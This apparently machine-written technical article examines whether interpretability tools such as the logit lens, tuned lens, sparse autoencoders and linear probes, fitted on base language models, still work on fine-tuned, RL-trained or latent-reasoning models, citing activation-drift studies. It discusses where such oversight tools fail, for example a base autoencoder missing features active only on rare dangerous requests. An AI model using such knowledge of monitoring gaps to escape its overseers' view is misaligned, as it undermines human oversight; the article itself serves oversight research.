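# Does the Origin of a Model's Representations Decide Whether Interpretability Tools Transfer?

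## What would it mean for a representation's origin to decide whether a tool works?

Interpretability is AI research that studies the internal computation of neural networks, not only their outputs. Much of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much of it relies on a few simple tools that turn a model's internal numbers into something a person can inspect. Researchers built those tools on models that read and write text. Some newer models learn from reasoning that another model wrote, some learn by trial and error against a reward, and some experimental ones do part of their reasoning in vectors that never become words. An overseer can't read that part of the reasoning, so it matters a lot whether the older tools still work.

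A representation's origin, or provenance, is the training history that produced it: the weights the model started from, the data, and the objective. Testing whether a tool built on text-trained models will fail on representations with a different origin takes some care, because a tool can fail for several reasons and can "work" in several senses.

### Activations, the residual stream and the unembedding matrix

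A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. The vector the model computes for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. After layer *n* it equals

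h = (token's starting vector) + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer *n*)

Most of the tools below read h. After the last layer, the model normalises h, which rescales it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix U, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, equal to the dot product of the normalised h with that token's column. A softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

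The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning fixed in advance. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Two models can therefore run the same computation in different coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, an Anthropic study, reports that real models depart somewhat from this picture, because single coordinates do have special significance. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. If that is right, training history can affect a representation in ways unrelated to whether the model learned from words.

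### The four tools

The **logit lens** treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h) = N(h) U

Here N is the model's own final normalisation and U is its unembedding matrix. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The lens requires no training and amounts to setting the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. It assumes that an activation from a middle layer already has the format the output step requires.

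That assumption fails for some ordinary models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave poor predictions on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M, all text models trained in the usual way. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often just the input token in more than half the layers. So we can conclude little from an unreadable result on an unusual model until we know how the lens performs on a conventional model with the same architecture.

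Belrose and colleagues proposed the **tuned lens** as a repair. It inserts a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) before the logit lens, with a separate map for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = N(hA + b) U

Researchers fit A and b by running ordinary text through the frozen model and minimising the KL divergence between the model's final distribution over tokens and the lens's. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they match. The fitting needs no human labels. A starts as the identity matrix and b as zero, so training begins with the plain logit lens and changes it only where that improves the match.

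The tuned lens assumes that an affine map can undo the change in format between layers, and that the model's final prediction is the right target. With this target, the learned maps can hide intermediate steps and produce readings that resemble the final output, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They cite evidence that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does.

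A **sparse autoencoder**, or SAE, breaks an activation into parts. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the basic form, which in the notation used here is

f = ReLU(hE + c)

ĥ = fD + d

The encoder E turns the activation h into a much longer vector f, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The decoder D then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from f. Each row of D is a direction in activation space, called a feature, and the matching entry of f gives how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises

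‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖f‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds up the entries of f and so pushes most of them to zero. A larger α gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. (Some later variants drop the penalty and simply keep the K largest entries.)

Researchers train an SAE, again without labels, on activations from one place in one model over a large body of text. They then work out what a feature means by looking at the passages on which it is most active. The method assumes that activations are sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues treat the broader idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

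The **linear probe** goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). It is a linear classifier for one chosen property, such as whether a request is harmful:

score = w · h + b

Researchers fit the weight vector w and the offset b on activations with known labels. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, says this takes a few hundred labelled examples. The probe assumes that a flat boundary in activation space separates the two classes. Its score depends only on the component of h along w, as Tsatsos notes, so an activation can move far in any perpendicular direction without changing the score. A probe may therefore still work after changes that make an SAE fail, because an SAE has to reconstruct the whole vector.

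### How a rotation can defeat a tool

In a toy model without normalisation, each activation has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. The columns of U are "8" = (1, 0), "9" = (0, 1) and "the" = (−1, 0). If the model has just computed 3 + 5 and holds the result as the activation (2, 0), the logits are 2, 0 and −2, and the logit lens gives "8" a probability of 0.87.

Now suppose another model represents its results in the same way, except that the whole space at this layer is rotated by a quarter turn. The activation for 8 is now at (0, 2). The logits become 0, 2 and 0, and the lens incorrectly reads "9" with probability 0.79. The activation for 9, which was at (0, 2) in the first model, is now at (−2, 0), where the lens incorrectly reads "the" with probability 0.87.

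The turn loses no information. The linear map that sends (x, y) to (y, −x) undoes it and restores both answers, and a tuned lens could learn that map from examples. A newly trained probe for "8" would use the direction (0, 1) instead of the old probe's (1, 0).

Whether a tool fails depends on which parts of the model have rotated. If the entire second model had rotated, including U, the logit lens would still return "8" because it uses that model's own U, but a probe or an SAE brought over from the first model would fail. The logit lens fails when a middle layer has rotated relative to the output and later layers rotate it back. It is therefore vulnerable to a mismatch inside one model, while a tool fitted on another model is also vulnerable to a mismatch between the models.

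Something close to the toy case occurs in practice. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models that each learned a single language. A search for the matching sentence in the other model succeeded 0.2 percent of the time with no map between the two activation spaces, and 88.7 percent of the time after a single rotation. Someone who tried only the unrotated comparison would have concluded that the models had nothing in common.

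### Frozen transfer, refitting and mapped transfer

"Does the tool transfer?" can mean three different things.

In frozen transfer, researchers take a tool fitted on one model and apply it unchanged to another model's activations. Tsatsos does this with probes, keeping even the original model's scaling of each coordinate. The two models must at least have activations of the same length. For example, a probe fitted on Qwen3-4B has 2,560 weights, so it cannot score activations from Qwen3.5-9B, which have 4,096 numbers.

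Refitting means training a new tool of the same kind on the new model. Tsatsos refits a probe on each successor model and uses its accuracy as a ceiling for the frozen probe's accuracy.

Mapped transfer keeps the fitted tool and learns a translation between the two activation spaces. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) run the same 600 unlabelled sentences through both models, centre the activations, and stack them into matrices X (old model) and Y (new model). They then use orthogonal Procrustes to find the rotation R that makes XR as close as possible to Y. A probe direction w in the old model becomes wR in the new one. The main advantage of this procedure is that it needs no labels for the new model. Where the original labelled texts are still available, they regard retraining as usually preferable, since it takes few resources. They intend the method for cases where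 the texts have been deleted or cannot be shared.

A map that fits the two spaces more closely can still translate worse. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, an unrestricted affine map had a smaller error than the rotation (0.439 against 0.689) but found the matching sentence less often. Unlike a rotation, which preserves every angle, an affine map can stretch some axes and shrink others. This lowers the average error but distorts the directions that a search or a probe depends on.

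The logit lens fits awkwardly into this scheme because it has no fitted parameters of its own to freeze or refit. Using it on a new model just means using that model's N and U, and the nearest thing to refitting it is training a tuned lens. When Belrose and colleagues move a tuned lens to a fine-tuned model, they make a hybrid, copying the maps A and b from the base model but taking U from the fine-tuned one.

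Comparing frozen transfer with refitting helps diagnose a failure. If the frozen tool fails but the refitted tool succeeds, the information is still there in a form the tool can handle, and only its coordinates have changed. If both fail, either the model does not hold the information at that point or it holds it in a form the tool cannot express. Refitting can mislead, though, because a classifier with enough freedom can find some pattern almost anywhere. Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and counting only the real probe's margin over it.

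### What counts as working

The weakest standard is that the tool reconstructs or predicts well by some numerical measure. For a tuned lens, the measure is the KL divergence between its prediction and the model's output. For an SAE, it can be the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. For a probe, it is usually the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

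A tool can score well on these measures and still produce output that people can't understand. An SAE may reconstruct activations accurately from features that nobody can name. A tuned lens may predict the final answer from an early layer without showing the steps that lead there. A stricter standard requires the output to have a readable meaning. For example, the lens should show "8" at the point where the written solution would have 3 + 5 = 8.

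Even a readable result may play no part in the computation. To test for a causal role, researchers intervene on the activation and watch the output. One method, amnesic probing, erases the direction a probe has found:

h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

If erasing the direction w makes the model do worse on the task, the model was using something along w. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour after an erasure proves little, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Another method, activation patching, copies an activation from the model's run on one input into its run on another to test whether the answer changes to match.

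A probe that fails to transfer can also make a causal test misleading. After the toy model's quarter turn, erasing along the old probe direction (1, 0) leaves the activation (0, 2) unchanged. A researcher using the frozen probe might conclude that the model doesn't use the number 8, when the erasure had no effect only because the probe's direction was wrong.

Claims about new kinds of model often rest on readability alone. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) object to this for models that reason in vectors. They found that patterns other researchers had taken as signs of reasoning also appear in control models.

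### The origins compared, and two meanings of "distillation"

Most language models begin with pretraining, in which a network with initially random weights learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train the resulting base model further, perhaps on example conversations (instruction tuning) or by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high score. Models trained from the same base all start from its weights, while separately pretrained models have no such common starting point, even if they learned from similar text.

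"Distillation" refers to two quite different procedures, and the difference matters for any claim about origin.

Trace distillation is fine-tuning on reasoning text that a stronger model wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known case. DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and Llama models for two to three passes over 800,000 samples, which it had prepared with its own reasoning model, R1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for instance, started with the weights of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. R1 contributed text but no weights, and the training never compared the two models' activations.

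Latent distillation trains a model to replace written reasoning with vectors. In Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, a single network plays both teacher and student. As teacher it learns to write out the reasoning and then the answer. As student it produces a short series of latent thoughts: it takes its last activation, passes it through a small network, and feeds the result back in where the next written token would have gone. After six of these it gives its answer. The training loss is a weighted sum,

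L = α L(teacher) + β L(student) + γ L(match)

where the first two terms score the text that each role produces. The matching term is the average absolute difference, over all layers, between the teacher's and the student's activations at one token, the one just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"). It adjusts only the student's side.

No term in this loss compares a latent thought with a word. The written reasoning affects the latent thoughts indirectly, through the answer they must support and the activation they must help reproduce. But the same weights are learning to write out the reasoning at the same time, and that could easily shape how the network reasons without words.

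### The hypothesis and its rivals

Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues proposed the hypothesis about origin in their post *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* They found that standard tools could read some of the latent thoughts of a small CODI model, and suggested that its joint training on natural language might be part of the reason. Models that learn latent reasoning by pure reinforcement learning, with no verbal teacher, "may develop more alien representations", so the logit lens might work less well on them.

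They offer this as a possibility and do not test it. It is also vague, because "alien" could mean several things. The model might hold familiar quantities in unfamiliar coordinates, as in the toy case, and a tuned lens or a new probe would recover them. It might hold them in a form that no linear tool can recover. Or it might compute with quantities people have no word for. Barez and colleagues allow for such concepts, which are coherent and reusable inside the network but have no natural human description. Refitting would solve the problem of coordinates, but a lens that outputs single tokens would still have no way to express a concept that has no name.

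Other explanations could account for the same successes and failures.

*Shared starting weights.* A tool may carry over from a base model to its descendant because further training left most of the representation in place. Tsatsos calls this premise the preserved-representation assumption, meaning that the successor's representation stays close enough to the base model's for the old classifier to still separate the classes. On this account, the kind of training matters less than how far it moved the activations. Reinforcement learning is an awkward case for the hypothesis here, because the available models trained by reinforcement learning alone had barely changed from their bases, and Tsatsos left them out of the main study for that reason. Those models reason in words, so they do not settle what would happen to latent thoughts, but they do show that training on a reward need not produce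 alien representations.

Some methods train a model so that its latent states can be decoded. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes a model that learns both to reason in latent thoughts and to translate them into text, with a loss on the written reasoning shaping how the latent thoughts form. If a tool can read such a model, it is because of that loss, which could in principle also be added to a model trained by reward. However, *LatentRAG* (2026), which studies a system that reasons and searches for documents in latent form, reports that latent tokens settle near related vocabulary without an explicit constraint, so such a constraint may be unnecessary. But a system built on a pretrained language model already has a vocabulary laid out in its activation space, so this result is as much evidence that starting weights matter as it is evidence against the need to train for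 decodability.

The logit lens makes sense because the residual stream gives every layer an additive path to the output. Architectural changes to that path could disrupt the lens however the model was trained. Looped models, which apply the same block of layers several times before they emit a token, are the obvious test. The lens's failures on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT-125M show that learning from text is not enough to make it work, though they do not identify the cause.

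Similar training data might lead separately trained models to resemble each other. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this idea, in which the models' representations converge, from a weak one, in which the models arrive at similar algorithms but encode them differently. They find the strong version less well supported, partly because the measures of representational similarity usually cited as evidence for it have proved fragile. If the strong version were true, a model's history would matter little once the data were similar enough. Under the weak version, frozen tools should fail between separately trained models, but refitted ones should often work.

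Separating these explanations requires comparisons that change one thing at a time. The cleanest test would train two copies of one base model with the same latent-reasoning design and the same problems, one on written solutions and the other on reward alone. If the logit lens could decode the reasoning steps in the first model but not the second, even though the second still relied on its latent thoughts, that would be strong evidence that origin decides whether the lens works. If a tuned lens then recovered the missing steps, the evidence would support only the narrower claim that origin affects the coordinates in which the model represents those steps.

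## How far does post-training move a model's representations?

Whether the preserved-representation assumption holds depends on how far each kind of training moves a model's activations. If rewards produce alien representations, reinforcement learning should move activations further than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. Measurements on models that reason in words mostly show that reinforcement learning moves activations less. However, the available measures miss different things, and most results come from short training runs on small models.

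### How researchers measure drift

The simplest measure is cosine similarity. Researchers run the same text through both models, take the activations h and h′ for the same token and layer, and compute

cos(h, h′) = (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

A cosine of 1 means the two activations point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The cosine compares coordinates directly, so it detects a rotation. But a large component common to all activations can hide changes in smaller components. If an activation changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine between the two is still 0.98, although a probe that reads the second coordinate would give the opposite answer.

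Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores coordinates and compares how the inputs relate to each other. Researchers stack the activations of *n* inputs as the rows of a matrix X for the old model and Y for the new one. The matrix K = XXᵀ then holds the dot product of every pair of inputs in the old model, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the new model. After centring both matrices,

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

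where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. CKA equals 1 when the inputs have the same relative arrangement in both models.

A rotation R of the whole space leaves CKA unchanged, since (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. The quarter turn in the earlier toy model would therefore have a CKA of 1 and still break every frozen probe. A high CKA is a good sign for a refitted or mapped tool, but it doesn't show that a frozen one will work.

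CKNNA, a nearest-neighbour variant of CKA, sums only over pairs of inputs that are among each other's *k* nearest neighbours in both models. It tests whether fine local structure remains. It is mostly insensitive to how distant groups of inputs have moved, and it can't detect a global rotation.

Researchers can also encode both activations with one SAE and compare which features are active. The overlap is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in either. If each activation has 32 active features and they share 27, the overlap is 27/37, or 0.73. This measure ignores how strongly each feature is active and anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. It can also exaggerate drift, because a feature barely above its threshold may switch off after a tiny change.

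### Reinforcement learning moves activations less than imitation

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on new tasks, including maths and science questions. It trained some copies with supervised fine-tuning. For maths, this was trace distillation, because the examples were solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. It trained other copies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, and there was no penalty for moving away from the original model.

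They then ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. Similarity to the base model, measured by CKNNA, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The paragraphs were unrelated to the training tasks, however. Activations on maths problems, which an overseer of a reasoning model would most want to read, may have moved further after reinforcement learning than activations on this text did.

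Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training text. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of fixed answers from outside the model, even if the model was unlikely to write them. GRPO is on-policy, meaning it trains on answers sampled from the current model, so it can only reweight answers the model already sometimes produces.

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer A with probability 0.6 and the correct answers B and C with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Discarding A and rescaling the rest gives B a probability of 0.75 and C a probability of 0.25. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that always use C could also make the model perfectly accurate, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that rescaling gives the smallest divergence of any distribution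 over only correct answers. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, repeated policy-gradient steps converge to the perfectly accurate model closest to the starting point. They acknowledge that real neural networks don't satisfy those conditions.

Their experiments support the explanation. On the science questions, two on-policy methods reached a given accuracy with less divergence than two methods that used outside answers. Whether the model also learned from wrong answers made little difference. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. In a toy task with handwritten digits, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

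This is some evidence against the origin hypothesis, because it suggests that a reward matters less than how far the training text is from what the model would have written anyway. But the follow-up experiments measured outputs and forgetting, and a model's activations can change while its outputs stay similar. In the digit task, the divergence in outputs explained 96 percent of the variance in forgetting, while the size of the activation change explained only 52 to 55 percent. The argument also applies only to a distribution over outputs, so it may not hold for vectors that a model never writes out.

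A broader comparison by Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, gives a similar ranking. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths and programming. For seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, they measured the distance between the average activations of positive and negative examples, then divided it by the same distance in the original model. Supervised fine-tuning shrank this distance for several concepts, while reinforcement learning largely preserved it.

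Supervised fine-tuning with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model gave intermediate results. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on maths, for instance, the ratio for refusal rose from 0.87 to 0.92 as the penalty grew. This again suggests that the amount of movement matters more than whether the training signal was a reward. But the ratio measures only distance, so a concept's direction could rotate without affecting it.

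### Which features reinforcement learning changes

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked individual features through 600 steps of GRPO training on maths, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They saved the model every 50 steps, which gave 13 checkpoints including the starting model. The model earned the reward only if it gave a correct answer inside prescribed markup, such as a pair of answer tags.

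Separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 at one checkpoint need not correspond to feature 500 at the next. Du and colleagues therefore pooled activations from all the checkpoints, trained one SAE with 12,288 features on the pool, and froze it. They call the method Fixed-SAE Track. They define the drift of a feature *f* as

Δ(*f*) = (mean activation of *f* at the last checkpoint) − (mean activation of *f* at the start)

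and measure it on the last token of the prompt.

With a separate SAE for each layer, the largest drift of any feature rose from 0.013 at layers 6 and 13 to 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27, near the output of this 28-layer model. The trend is more informative than the absolute sizes, since Du and colleagues elsewhere report drifts of 0.47 and 0.81 for a single feature in two GRPO runs. Overlap with the base model's active features fell steadily to 0.716. The SAE always keeps 32 features active, so this would mean replacing about five of them on a typical prompt.

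Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger respond to arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters, and breaks between paragraphs or reasoning steps. The ones that weakened respond more to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text.

To test whether these features had any effect, Du and colleagues added the amplified directions to the base model's activations at layer 27:

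h′ = h + α (sum of the amplified features' directions)

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Wrapper present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with steering (α = 10) | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning, but the detailed results imply that, by the strict standard in the first column, it recovers slightly more than the whole gain. Either way, most of the gain is in formatting. Correctness regardless of format barely changed, and the confidence intervals for all three models overlap.

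Features involved in the arithmetic itself were harder to transplant. Removing one set of them from the trained model cut its accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 35.8 to 24.2 percent. But when Du and colleagues artificially activated the same features in the base model, accuracy rose by only about 6 percentage points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning.

This study does not test frozen transfer, because its SAE was trained on activations from the later checkpoints too and could learn features for whatever reinforcement learning introduced. The SAE's unexplained variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539 over reinforcement learning, which shows that one dictionary can reconstruct activations from all the checkpoints about equally well. A dictionary fitted on the base model alone might have done worse. The SAE also misses more than half of the variance, and drift in the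 missing part would not appear in any of these results. Finally, the activations come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning.

### Supervised fine-tuning, by task and layer

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, separately on four tasks, using 2,000 examples for each task except tool calling, which had only 50. Chopra then compared activations before and after training, both directly and through an SAE fitted on the original model.

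| Training task | Measure | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | Activation cosine | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| | SAE feature cosine | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| Maths | Activation cosine | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| | SAE feature cosine | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | Activation cosine | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| | SAE feature cosine | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
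| Tool calling | Activation cosine | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 |
| | SAE feature cosine | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

Fine-tuning may have changed the model more than the high cosine similarities between activations suggest. Even at a cosine of 0.960, the perpendicular component is 28 percent as long as the activation. If much of the activation's length is common to all inputs, as in the (10, 1) example, that component could be large compared with the part that distinguishes one input from another. The SAE's thresholds may then amplify the difference further. The true extent of the change probably lies between the two sets of figures.

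Drift was largest at layer 22 on both measures, and Du and colleagues also found the most drift in late layers under reinforcement learning. For logical inference, a single direction accounted for 79 percent of the variance in the change at layer 7, but only 33 percent at layer 22. A probe perpendicular to that direction would therefore be unaffected by most of the early change, while the late change is spread over more directions and is harder to avoid.

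Chopra also concludes that safety training is unusual in affecting early layers most, based on 30 altered features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The difference seems to come mostly from the counting method, which lists ten altered features for each unusual direction of change and found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. By either cosine in the table, safety training moved layer 22 further than layer 7, as the other tasks did.

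The content of the training data can affect how far representations move, even when the objective stays the same. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B 10,000 invented facts about which countries made-up places are in. They measured drift as 1 minus the cosine at layer 14, on real places left out of the training. Drift reached about 5 percent during the first pass through the data, as the model learned the question format. It stayed there when the made-up places had random codes for names, but rose to about 11 percent when they had city-like names such as "Bergadena". A penalty that kept the model's outputs near those of an earlier snapshot held drift at about 5 percent even with the city-like names.

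Developers can also limit the movement through the weights. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds the penalty

λ ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²

where W₀ is an original weight matrix, W is its current version, and the columns of U and V are the dominant directions of W₀. In three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on maths, ordinary fine-tuning rotated these directions and shifted the average activations, and the penalty reduced both effects. The evidence on activations is fairly coarse, since it consists of averages plotted in two dimensions. Still, together with Kaplan and colleagues' result it suggests that the same kind of training can move a model by very different amounts.

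### Sparse changes to the weights

Comparisons of weights also suggest that reinforcement learning is conservative. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. The paper counts methods that learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers as reinforcement learning. For the four models that learned from their own samples, the range was 68.5 to 86 percent.

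Activations can still change. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the changes had almost full rank, so they could affect nearly every direction in activation space. For example, if training alters only the diagonal of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it changes 0.02 percent of the entries but can affect every coordinate of the output.

Some of the sparsity is also due to rounding. These models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so rounding erases much smaller updates. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, performance was identical and the sparsity vanished. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) also calls the sparsity a surface artifact, but attributes it to a real bias that rounding makes visible. According to the paper, the pretrained model's geometry steers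 updates into particular regions of the weights and away from the dominant directions, which rotate less than they do under supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning also doesn't seem to need one particular set of weights. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a random 1 percent or less of the parameters matched full reinforcement learning. The count of unchanged weights is a poor guide to whether a tool will transfer. The lower rotation is more relevant, but it is also a property of the weights, so it is only indirect evidence about activations.

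### Do short runs predict long ones?

Leading developers train much larger models for much longer than 600 steps. Du and colleagues found that about 86 percent of the total amplification of features took place in the first 50 steps. This may not show that drift soon levels off, because their learning rate was shrinking on a schedule, which they blame for the early plateau in performance. When they restarted from the plateau with a constant learning rate and trained for 2,000 more steps, correctness regardless of format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent. They don't report drift for this longer run, so we don't know how much the features changed as the model's reasoning improved.

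There is some evidence that the changes continue. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same data in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. They compared the results with a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that encodes two models' activations into one list of features and has a separate decoder for each model. For each feature they computed

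share = ‖d(new)‖ / (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(new)‖)

where d(base) and d(new) are the feature's directions in the two decoders and ‖·‖ here adds up the absolute values of the entries. A share of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means that only the new model uses it.

Most features had a share near 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, which then settled. Reinforcement learning made smaller changes, but they continued throughout training. A short run may therefore show most of the effect of supervised fine-tuning on the features but miss later changes from reinforcement learning.

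The on-policy argument isn't conclusive either. Each update stays close to the current model rather than the original, so many small updates can add up to a large change. The proof that training ends at the nearest perfectly accurate model assumes a single fixed reward, but a long run may go through many tasks and rewards.

The best evidence at large scale comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from its V3 base model for more than 8,000 steps. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86 percent of its weights had not changed, a figure within the range for much smaller models. This suggests that a long run need not change most of the weights. But the other 14 percent amounts to tens of billions of weights, and this comparison didn't measure activations. Both models are public, so researchers could run the same text through each and measure how much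 their activations differ.

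## Do sparse autoencoders and tuned lenses trained on a base model work on its fine-tuned versions?

An SAE or a tuned lens trained on a base model may keep working on its fine-tuned versions if post-training moves activations only a little. Both tools usually do keep working on chat models, at least by numerical measures. Whether an SAE's features keep their meaning is less clear, and there is little direct evidence on reasoning models.

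### The splice test

Explained variance shows how closely an SAE reconstructs activations, but the part it misses may or may not matter to the model. The splice test measures this. Researchers run text through the model up to the SAE's layer, replace each activation h with the reconstruction ĥ, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. They then compare the model's loss, the average of −ln(probability of the actual next token), with and without the replacement:

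added loss = L(SAE) − L(model)

An added loss of 0.10 means that the probability of the correct token typically fell by about 10 percent. Researchers often rescale the result:

loss recovered = (L(zero) − L(SAE)) / (L(zero) − L(model))

where L(zero) is the loss after replacing the activations with zeros.

In 2024, researchers applied this test to the chat versions of three models. For each, they trained one SAE on a middle layer of the base model and another on the same layer of the chat model, both using text from the Pile, a large public collection. They then spliced each SAE into the chat model.

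| Chat model | SAE trained on | Added loss | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| | Chat | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Base | 0.24 | 97.64% | 59.2% |
| | Chat | 0.43 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
| Gemma v1 2B | Base | 6.99 | 25.32% | −1,499% |
| | Chat | 0.06 | 99.40% | 79.1% |

On Mistral-7B, the base SAE looks almost as good as the chat SAE by loss recovered but clearly worse by variance explained. This is partly because loss recovered is measured relative to the effect of zeroing a middle layer, which raises the model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37. The base SAE raises the loss only to 1.80, so it recovers (10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70), or 98.85 percent. It adds about a quarter more loss than the chat SAE (0.10 versus 0.08), but that difference is tiny relative to the 8.67 added by zeroing the layer.

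Explained variance counts errors in every direction equally, while the loss counts only errors that change the next-token prediction. Fine-tuning may mostly reweight old features and add a few new ones that have little effect on the average prediction. A base SAE would miss the new ones, which would lower the explained variance but barely affect the loss. A small change in loss isn't very reassuring for an overseer, because missing a feature that is active only on rare, dangerous requests would also barely affect the average loss.

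The Qwen result shows another problem with using loss to judge SAEs. The base SAE explained much less of the variance than the chat SAE but added less loss. Chat training may have made this model worse at predicting ordinary text, and the base SAE may undo some of that change because it can rebuild activations only from the base model's features. On users' prompts, splicing in the base SAE even reduced the chat model's loss, from 4.20 to 3.69. So an SAE can do well on the splice test by removing what fine-tuning added, which may be what a researcher wants to see.

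Both of Mistral's SAEs did worse on the chat model's own answers to about 50 instructions. The model's loss on these answers was only 0.16, because it had chosen the most likely token each time. The loss rose to 0.46 with the chat SAE and 0.49 with the base SAE, which means the probability of a typical token fell from about 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.61, respectively. Both SAEs still recovered more than 97 percent of the loss, so an SAE can score high on this measure and still make the model's predictions much worse.

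### Replications on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Google's researchers found a similar result on Gemma 2 9B, using 1,024 responses generated by the chat model. SAEs trained on the base model added almost as little loss as SAEs trained on the chat model, but again left more variance unexplained.

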